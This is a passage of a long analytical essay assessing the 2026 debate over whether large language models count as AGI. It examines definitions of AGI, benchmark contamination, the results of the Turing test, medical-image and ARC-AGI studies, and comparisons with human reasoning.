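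This is a problem for the reply, which criticises Chen and colleagues for treating success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI. Twelve years before the reply, the man who popularised the term had offered the same test as a fairly simple way to recognise AGI. Other people in the field set tasks too. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* proposes seven scenarios as milestones on the way to AGI. In the reply's favour, a robot that earns a degree has coped with years of varied work, which is very different from answering a few hundred exam questions. The early AGI researchers wanted flexibility, but many also thought a hard enough test could reveal it.

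### The companies' definitions

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." METR lists two more that depend on economic results, one based on $100 billion in profits and the other on 10% annual growth in world output.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that economic definitions reduce scientific and social questions to economic ones, and they suspect that developers prefer definitions that suit their products. That suspicion is reasonable, but the economic definitions are demanding. A machine that beats people at most paid work has done more than one that matches an ordinary person at most cognitive tasks, so a company that adopts the charter's wording makes it harder for itself to announce AGI. Chen and colleagues don't use an economic definition, and their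 claim would be harder to defend if they did.

A scheme from Google DeepMind is a better example of weakening. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues sorted AI systems into levels of performance and placed ChatGPT on the lowest level of general AI, which they named "Emerging AGI". To qualify, a system needs only to match or slightly surpass an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris told Scientific American that the group had deliberately looked at what a system can do instead of how it does it. One of her co-authors, Shane Legg, had originally suggested the term AGI. Anyone who wants to call a language model "AGI" of some sort can cite this scheme and easily leave out the word "emerging".

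### The 57% score

The third and most recent work, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus is a co-author, as are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrower ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version with sixteen broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the bodily ones and settle on ten, each worth 10 points out of 100. They split the points among narrower skills and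 describe tasks for each skill, many of which they adapted from tests for people. They count a machine that earns all 100 points as an AGI.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
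| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result. The memory tasks include recalling an address from earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Developers partly compensate by letting a model read very long texts at once, so it can look back at material it never learned. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality.

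No later model seems to have an official score, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 table's figures. Anyone can grade a newer model, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. GPT-6 Astra would probably do better than GPT-5 on reasoning, given its results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. The 57% figure does not measure the models of December 2026.

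Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues as reaffirming that robustness, dependable generalisation beyond benchmarks and resistance to systematic failure are "essential criteria" for AGI. The paper supports part of this claim. Hendrycks and colleagues tell evaluators to rephrase questions, or use similar new ones, in case a company has trained its model on the test. They also treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient, and they plainly think GPT-5 falls short of AGI.

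But robustness isn't one of the ten abilities, and avoiding hallucinations is worth only four points out of a hundred. The item closest to what the reply means by flexibility is probably "adaptation", which is worth one point and which GPT-5 failed. The paper illustrates it with a card-sorting test where the subject has to infer an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt.

The method also fits poorly with the reply's claim that AGI originally meant something other than success on "fixed or curated task batteries", because Hendrycks and colleagues use batteries of tasks throughout. Marcus might answer that a battery can show that AGI is absent but not that it is present, but their paper rules this out by saying that a score of 100% signifies AGI. Legg and Hutter, another of the reply's three authorities, disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues on the point for which the reply cites them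 both. In 2007 they argued against judging machines by tests designed for people, pointing out that a program might combine separate tricks for common IQ questions, get a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else.

Chen and colleagues could object to the score for a different reason. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing but be no less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that full marks represent someone who has mastered every tested area, and that a college degree wouldn't guarantee this. Their total measures how far a model is from an unusually well-rounded person, whereas Chen and colleagues ask whether it has passed the minimum that we accept in people. A model could fall well short of full marks and still meet that minimum. However, a model that scored zero for storing new memories would resemble a person with severe amnesia, and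 it is hard to say whether such a person can do almost all cognitive tasks, as the informal definition requires.

### The opposite charge

People who believe AGI has arrived accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts, or raising the standard each time a machine meets it. In their 2023 Noema essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many defects. They thought later generations would likewise recognise ChatGPT and its rivals as the first AGI, despite their flaws. Fixing every flaw, they wrote, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

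They gave four reasons why people resisted this conclusion: healthy scepticism about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic consequences. They attributed Marcus's resistance to the second, because he holds that a robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Critics like him, they said, keep finding gaps in what models can do and presenting them as fundamental flaws. They advised critics to wait a few weeks before calling AI "hype" again, since newer models were closing the gaps so fast.

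Critics were objecting to the Turing test long before any LLM could pass it, although recent events can look like a clear case of moved goalposts. Goertzel accepted the test in 2014, GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025, and a year later Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dismissed such tests as easy to game. But Legg and Hutter had already noted in 2007 that judges had taken clearly unintelligent programs for people, and had taken at least one person for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare. Marcus has held the same position since at least 2016, when he co-authored an article on the need to move beyond the test.

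The charge is stronger against the field as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as a "constantly moving goalpost", whose criteria shift as machines master one task after another. Legg and Hutter observed that people once regarded feats of memory and calculation as hallmarks of intelligence, but stopped when computers could do them easily.

Some of these changes were justified. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that followed a simple pattern and still passed them all. It's better to keep the concept and improve the tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly say that people should amend a test that isn't sufficient. They reject only what they call prescriptive criticism, which demands that a system both pass the test and have a particular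 design. By this standard the reply's second complaint, about novelty, is legitimate, and its third is the kind of criticism they reject.

Both accusations can be true, since they are about different people. DeepMind's lowest level made it easier to use the word "AGI", and some sceptics have dropped tests only after a machine passed them.

### Which part is about words?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls a dispute from 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More results of the same kind couldn't have settled that disagreement.

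Some of the disagreement in the February exchange is about the definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues accept a system that makes confident errors and needs a user to set its tasks, whereas Marcus requires reliability, and his reply with Quattrociocchi and Capraro adds autonomous pursuit of goals. Both sides could agree on a model's every success and failure and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Older usage doesn't settle the question, because Voss asked for autonomy in 2002, while Legg and Hutter's agents pursue whatever goals their environment rewards.

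The reply would have a stronger historical case if it concentrated on learning. Voss defined AGI as the ability to learn anything, and Hendrycks and colleagues still treat the storage of new knowledge as a tenth of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and largely set aside how it gained those abilities. This does depart from what the people who popularised the term had in mind, though perhaps defensibly.

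Other parts of the dispute are factual. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rested their claim on the ability of LLMs to perform tasks that their designers never envisioned, whether from a description or from a few examples. They did not redefine AGI as a high benchmark score, and they warned about exams for which developers had specially tuned their models. Goertzel used almost the same criterion that year and came to the opposite conclusion. He called LLMs "closed-scope" systems, whose scope looks general only because it includes so many of the tasks that people have written about on the internet. Humans, he said, keep inventing tasks that nobody had any idea how to do a century earlier. To settle this disagreement, researchers would have to test models on problems that differ from anything in their training data and see how much of their ability remains.

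## Do high test scores show flexible competence in the real world?

In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that high test scores do not show flexible competence, and much of their case against the essay depends on this claim. They accept that a generally intelligent machine would presumably do well on benchmarks, but deny that doing well on benchmarks, even many at once, shows that a machine is generally intelligent. They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and leaves out the real-world context, so a high score reveals little about how the model will cope with novelty, uncertainty or a change of goal.

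They offer two pieces of evidence from tests. They consider the Turing test easy to game, and they cite a study in which leading models got medical exam questions right for the wrong reasons. (They also cite AI's modest effects in the workplace, but those depend on much more than the models.) Neither piece of test evidence supports quite as much as they claim, and researchers have since published more direct tests of the question.

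### How a score can mislead

**Contamination** means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Developers train LLMs on huge amounts of web text, which includes many exam questions and their answers. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell writes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. She takes this as a strong sign that the older problems were in GPT-4's training data.

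**Training towards the test** means training a model on thousands of practice questions that resemble the real ones, which can be done without any leak. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this "teaching to the test". The model does get better at that kind of question, like a student who works through past papers, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds. They say the practice has become more common as the financial stakes have grown, which is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it.

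**Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Mitchell describes a neural network that was very good at distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs, but was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler. Rulers were common in the photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. In a clinic that photographed every mole with a ruler, the network would produce many false alarms.

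Anyone can create a small distribution shift by rewording a question. Mitchell reports that researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

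To see how these effects combine, suppose a test has 100 questions, 40 of which have leaked. Model A has memorized the answers to those 40. It can solve 60% of the questions it wasn't trained on, but only 50% if the wording is unfamiliar. Model B was trained on none of the questions and solves 70% whatever the wording. Rewording also changes the numbers in the questions, so memorized answers no longer help.

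| Version of the test | A, on the 40 leaked questions or their replacements | A, on the other 60 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 40 | 36 | **76** | **70** |
| New questions in the same style | 24 | 36 | **60** | **70** |
| Reworded questions | 20 | 30 | **50** | **70** |

Model A leads on the original test but trails by 20 points on the reworded one. Its score falls 26 points in all, 16 because its memory no longer helps and 10 because the wording is unfamiliar. A tester who only reworded the questions would see the 26-point drop but would need the middle row to separate the two causes. Even that row wouldn't reveal training towards the test, because such training prepares a model for new questions in the same style. To detect it, a tester has to use a different kind of task.

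In general, if a model remembers a share $c$ of the answers and can solve a share $s$ of the remaining questions, its score is $c + (1-c)s$, of which the leak adds $c(1-s)$. For model A, the leak adds 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. For a model that could solve 95% of the questions without it, the same leak would add only 2 points. Contamination therefore raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, and it becomes a less convincing explanation for high scores as models get better at new questions.

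### What GPT-4.5 did to pass the Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran the experiment behind the essay's 73% figure. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the essay.) *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes their version, which is close to Turing's original game. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with two witnesses at once, another participant and a machine, who both tried to pass for human. After five minutes the interrogator had to pick the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

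A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it instead of the real person. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

Three of the machines were LLMs: GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the older GPT-4o. The fourth was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included GPT-4o and ELIZA as baselines, partly to check that interrogators were paying enough attention to spot a weak machine.

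Jones and Bergen tested both GPT-4.5 and Llama with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it some background such as recent news. In the other, they added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop, and doesn't know much about the world or pretend to. They chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts.

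| Machine | Prolific | Undergraduates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | **73%** |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | **56%** |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | **38%** |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | **36%** |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | **23%** |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | **21%** |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, the model's win rate was not significantly below chance with the Prolific group, but was clearly below chance with the undergraduates.

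At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o, which can write programs and answer medical questions, did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. A test of intelligence should have put them far apart. Many interrogators who picked ELIZA as the human said it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, so it gained by not sounding the way they expected an AI to sound.

The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style. Treating a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign of humanity was one of the more reliable strategies. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

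They also defend the result against the complaint that the people who wrote the persona deserve the credit. They call this "a distinction without a difference", since the ease with which LLMs adapt to instructions is part of what makes them flexible. They add that the model can't have won by simple tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Both points have some merit. But people tried several prompts and chose the best, and the character they chose gave the model a good excuse for saying little.

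The reply's example of gaming the test is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. At an event in London in 2014, it convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The organisers had set the bar at 30%, so they announced that it had passed. The boy's age and second-language English excused his ignorance and odd sentences, much as the 19-year-old's shyness did for GPT-4.5. But Goostman's 33% is not far above ELIZA's 23%, allowing for differences between the two events, whereas interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over real people nearly three times out of four.

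Quattrociocchi and colleagues also blame the "gullibility of non-expert evaluators". An earlier online experiment gives this some support. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, against 66% for people, and that participants who knew more about LLMs were better at detecting the machines. In the 2025 study, however, neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. That study didn't specifically recruit experts, who might have done better.

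The reply's criticism of the test is therefore largely right, but it is less clearly fair to the essay. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accurately write that Chen and his co-authors treat success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI, and they give this as their example of an argument that rests on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues open with the 73% and leave out the 36% in that passage. But they continue with "This is far from all" and list gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that LLMs helped leading mathematicians to prove, scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed, and solutions to PhD exam problems. The Turing test is only the lowest of the three tiers that Johnson describes.

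So the reply's example comes from the weakest part of the essay's evidence. Some of the stronger evidence, such as joint work with mathematicians, isn't a benchmark result, and a general argument against benchmarks doesn't apply to it. Jones and Bergen recommend treating the Turing test as one kind of evidence among several, which is roughly how the essay uses it.

### Medical questions without the pictures

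The reply's better evidence comes from medicine. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on multiple-choice questions that pair a short description of a patient with an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. They then altered the questions in various ways and retested the models, leaving DeepSeek's out of the later rounds. Most of these stress tests used questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

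GPT-5's results give a good idea of the pattern:

| What Gu and colleagues changed | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the image (JAMA) | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Removed the image (NEJM) | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Removed the image where the answer depends on it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reordered the options, with the image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Reordered the options, without the image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
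| Replaced all wrong options with irrelevant ones, with the image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Replaced all wrong options with irrelevant ones, without the image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Swapped the image for one that fits a different option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer the 175 questions in the middle rows without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 scored almost 38%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about the same. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. Refusing lowers an exam score, but a patient would want a model to refuse when the image is missing.

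A model might do better than chance on a question it lacks the information to answer because it has memorised the question, has learned which diagnoses are common, or the options contain a hint. The replacement test narrows this down a little. Gu and colleagues swapped the wrong options for irrelevant ones taken from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's advantage over chance disappeared and its score fell to exactly 20%, so the original options had evidently helped it guess. With the image, the same change raised its score to 91%, so the model does use the pictures, and fairly well when the wrong options are easy to rule out.

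The most worrying result came when Gu and colleagues kept the text of each question but replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct. A model that was reading the picture should have changed its answer. GPT-5 lost 32 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33, o4-mini 34 and o3 24, while GPT-4o, which had done badly to begin with, gained 5. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to read, and the test had 40 questions, so a fall of 32 points is about 13 answers. Still, losses that large in four models are hard to explain unless the models had learned to associate certain answers with certain questions.

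The reply condenses all this into the claim that models "remain accurate despite missing key inputs yet become unstable under minor distribution shifts" and produce fluent but flawed reasoning. The last part of that claim holds up, because Gu and colleagues found explanations that described features that weren't in the image, and others that gave invented reasons for right answers.

The rest is too strong. A score of 38% is well above chance but not accurate. The models' much higher scores on JAMA questions without images are weaker evidence against them than they appear, because clinicians judged most of those questions answerable from the text. Reordering the options, the truly minor change, raised GPT-5's score by eight questions with the image and lowered it by ten out of 175 without it. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to chance but read the loss as a sign of reliance on superficial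 patterns. It would be more consistent to suspect chance in both.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the study by Gu and colleagues as evidence that models "degrade in real-world settings". But Gu and colleagues altered exam questions and compared models with each other. They didn't test the models in hospitals or compare them with doctors. They also report that newer models did better than older ones even under stress, and call these real but modest gains in capability. The study does establish the narrower but still important point that, in 2025, a model could get a high score on a medical exam without having the skill the exam was supposed to measure.

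### The hardest exam and the easiest

Humanity's Last Exam shows how fast a score can rise. More than 1,000 specialists contributed questions, which cover over 100 subjects, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. When the exam came out in January 2025, the best model tested, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. By the end of January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools, so the comparison with the early scores isn't exact, but tools alone can hardly account for a ninefold increase.

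The figure of 38.3% comes from the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), which appeared three days before the essay. Like the later reply, it argued that higher scores meant only that models had got better at the kinds of questions in the exam, which had become "a target to optimise against". This may be partly true, since a famous exam attracts effort, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise came from practice on similar questions. But those questions cover advanced mathematics and dozens of other academic subjects, and getting much better at all of them is not a narrow achievement.

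The exam's makers were more careful about what a good result would mean, writing in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that it would suggest expert-level ability on "closed-ended academic questions", which have one definite answer that a marker can check. They also found that the early models were badly overconfident, with an average gap of more than 70 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy. The published version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* only days before the essay. It explains that they made the exam so hard because LLMs already scored over 90% on popular older benchmarks, so researchers could no longer use such tests to tell strong models apart.

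In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that are easy for people and measured whether models get them right every time. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them (there are four).

The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of close variants of one task. Kelly and colleagues wrote the first question of each family themselves, so that it wouldn't be in any training data. They kept it only if at least one of five models made a mistake in four attempts. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, they are keeping 432 of the questions private, which will make contamination and training towards the test harder.

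Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single attempt, the best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When a model had four attempts and needed to succeed only once, those five could solve every family of question variants. But when a model had to get all the variants right on every attempt, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Smaller models did far worse, and for one of the 18, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 points.

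The strictest measure requires a model to give sixteen correct answers per family, from four attempts at each of four variants. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families, with close to perfect performance on the rest.

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helps much less with these than with text. According to Rojas, the main kinds are misjudging position, direction or a path in an image (31% of the wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

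Two other recent benchmarks give similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual problems by cause. Perception accounts for 53% of the failures, missing what a picture implies but doesn't show for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. When five or more models failed the same task, most of them usually failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities, and GPT-6 Astra comes first or joint first in 14 of them. Yet the best score by any model on recognising text in images is 45.3%. Before the benchmark's makers added Astra, all eight models in the comparison had failed 62% of the counting questions in all three runs.

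Kelly and colleagues selected questions that a model had already got wrong, so 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. It does support the reply on a point where the essay is weak. Chen and colleagues count breadth and depth, and a single-attempt score of 97% seems to show plenty of both. But some users need many correct steps in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time at each step and never catches its own mistakes, it will fail a 23-step task more often than it succeeds.

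### Tests built for novelty

None of this shows how well models handle really new situations, an ability that the reply says general intelligence requires. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to test that ability. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the first one in 2019. It consists of visual puzzles, and knowing a lot of facts doesn't help much in solving them. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

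The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 and was hard for LLMs at first. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test*, more than 400 people tried it and averaged 60%, far above any model at the time. That year's competition winner scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles in December 2026, and that the winner reached 91.25%.

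That is a striking rise, but the teams were competing for prizes on a puzzle format they had known for well over a year. A sceptic could fairly call this training towards the test, since the type of puzzle stays the same even though the puzzles are new each time.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this objection harder to sustain. It appeared in March 2026, the month after the exchange in *Nature*. Its puzzles are interactive, and the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of whether AI agents can "adapt on the fly". General-purpose models, not just specialised entries, have achieved some of the high scores.

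In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement highlighted a score of 99.9%, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. Both scores are correct, but they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, for instance by showing it the current state of the game and storing its notes. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it decides to keep, while the higher score needed an adapter designed for OpenAI's model.

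The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, slightly overstates the harness's role, since even the lower score is a strong result and no harness would get a weak model to 99.9%. But 37 points is a big difference for the same underlying model. The persona had a similar effect on GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test. In both cases the best score depended on people first finding a set-up that suited the model, and people who use another set-up may get much worse results.

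On the day of the release, Marcus called the system "pretty impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was pleased that it appeared to build explicit symbolic models of the game worlds, which he had long argued AI needed. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He wrote that the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

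That position is reasonable, but it concedes more than the reply did. In February Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus could write that strong benchmark results often provide "little evidence of robustness under novelty". Seven months later a general model was working out the rules of unfamiliar games, and in most levels it needed fewer moves than the median person. Models have also improved at new mathematics problems, which they can't have memorised. By June the best model could solve six or seven out of ten at research level, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Contamination can't explain results like these, but they don't show whether the ability extends to tasks that are messier than a game and have no clear way of keeping score.

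### People also fail

Chen and colleagues hold that nobody should ask more of a machine than of a person. People don't always do well on reworded questions either, so if sensitivity to wording ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it. In a card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, most people fail to work out which cards would test an abstract rule about letters and numbers. Most succeed when a rule with the same logic is about who is old enough to drink beer.

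*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and LLMs share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. In one of its questions, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the participant has to say where Chicago is now in relation to him (on his left). To test whether people's mistakes on causal questions were consistent or noise, the researchers showed 70 participants again the questions they had got wrong. The first and second answers agreed only moderately. Some human errors therefore vary from one attempt to the next, and a person who had to give sixteen right answers in a row would lose marks for them too.

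The closest human parallel to the image swap is in *FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether people and models can keep track of a scene when something in it moves. People got 84% of the questions right when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. On questions about which things are nearer, they scored 54% when the answer had changed, and every mistake was the answer that would have been right before the movement. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on questions comparing positions (94.2% to 87.2%) and on whether things were within a certain distance (85.6% to 71.3%). People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, people did something very like what Gu and colleagues criticised in GPT-5, and a newer model outperformed them on a visual task.

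People respond consistently to other kinds of material. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) finds that people's answers to personality questionnaires hardly change when researchers reword the items, with consistency scores between 0.88 and 0.93 out of 1 on the traits it singles out. But the participants were well educated and under 31, and knowing whether you are outgoing is much easier than solving a problem.

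The human data make it unreasonable to treat every failure on a reworded question as proof that there is no intelligence behind the answers, but they don't make human and machine scores interchangeable. Mitchell observes that in people, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills, and that this isn't so for AI. Human exams depend on this link between skills. An examiner can assume that a student who solves a hard geometry problem can also count the mugs on a table, but that assumption still needs checking for the models of late 2026.

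## Does it matter how a system produces its answers?

Behaviourist psychologists studied what animals and people do without considering their inner states. In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse those who announce AGI of making a similar mistake by treating behaviour as decisive without asking what produced it. Behaviourism was useful, they write, but cognitive psychologists showed that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They conclude that a model's resemblance to people gives "no insight" into whether it has the capacities that matter, such as judgement, error correction and reliable generalisation.

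The premise is hard to dispute, because a pupil can answer 144 to "12 times 12" by working it out or by remembering it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. But "no insight" goes too far, because a wide range of answers can rule out many processes. A pupil who also gets 37 times 83 and 46 times 79 right almost certainly hasn't memorised the answers.

### The pigeon and the lookup table

As an example, the reply cites a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without. The birds could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that this "does not imply abstraction, transfer, or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context".

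The birds could sort photographs they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorised each picture. They must have picked up something that photographs of people tend to share, which is a modest kind of transfer. Herrnstein and Loveland called their paper "Complex visual concept in the pigeon", so they seem to have read the result more generously than the reply does. But sorting photographs doesn't show what the birds had picked up, which might have been anything from a rough idea of a person to a cluster of shapes and colours. A researcher could investigate this by showing them silhouettes, drawings or shop-window dummies. Those tests would also measure behaviour, so the pigeon result supports wider testing but gives little reason to distrust behavioural evidence in general.

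Psychologists have tested LLMs in this way. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classic task in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A person who can't see inside will believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted this. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but the model often still predicted that the person would believe it was chocolate. It had evidently not reached its earlier correct answers by tracking what the person could see. Pi and colleagues (2025) then found that many errors of this kind disappeared when they spelled out what transparency implies. This suggests that the errors came partly from gaps in the models' knowledge of transparent bags, and less from their grasp of beliefs. These researchers all learned something about how the models produced their answers without examining their internals.

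In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation entirely by looking things up. Its builders have listed every possible conversation of a certain length and written a sensible next line for each. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the line beside it. At Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin used such a table to argue against the essay, though he didn't mention Block. He argued that the table could handle any task that uses a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. In his view, all the intelligence would belong to the people who programmed it.

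No one could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, sequences of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, because his point is conceptual. The table shows that a system can produce good output without being intelligent, and he is right that this refutes anyone who simply equates good output with intelligence. (Legg and Hutter accept the consequence and would call the table intelligent.) The table is a stronger objection to Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence, which is based on abilities, than to their inference. They argue that intelligence is the best explanation of what LLMs do, and a table too large to exist can't be a competing explanation.

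Maudlin also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs "need not be bigger than the visible universe". This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A lookup table covering every conversation would be too big to build, and an LLM can't be one because it has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are conversations it can take part in. It must therefore work out most of its answers somehow, and the lookup table example doesn't help us decide whether that process amounts to intelligence.

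### How people and models judged the news

The reply's main evidence that people and models reach similar verdicts by different routes is an experiment from Quattrociocchi's group in Rome. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had both people and models rate the reliability of news outlets.

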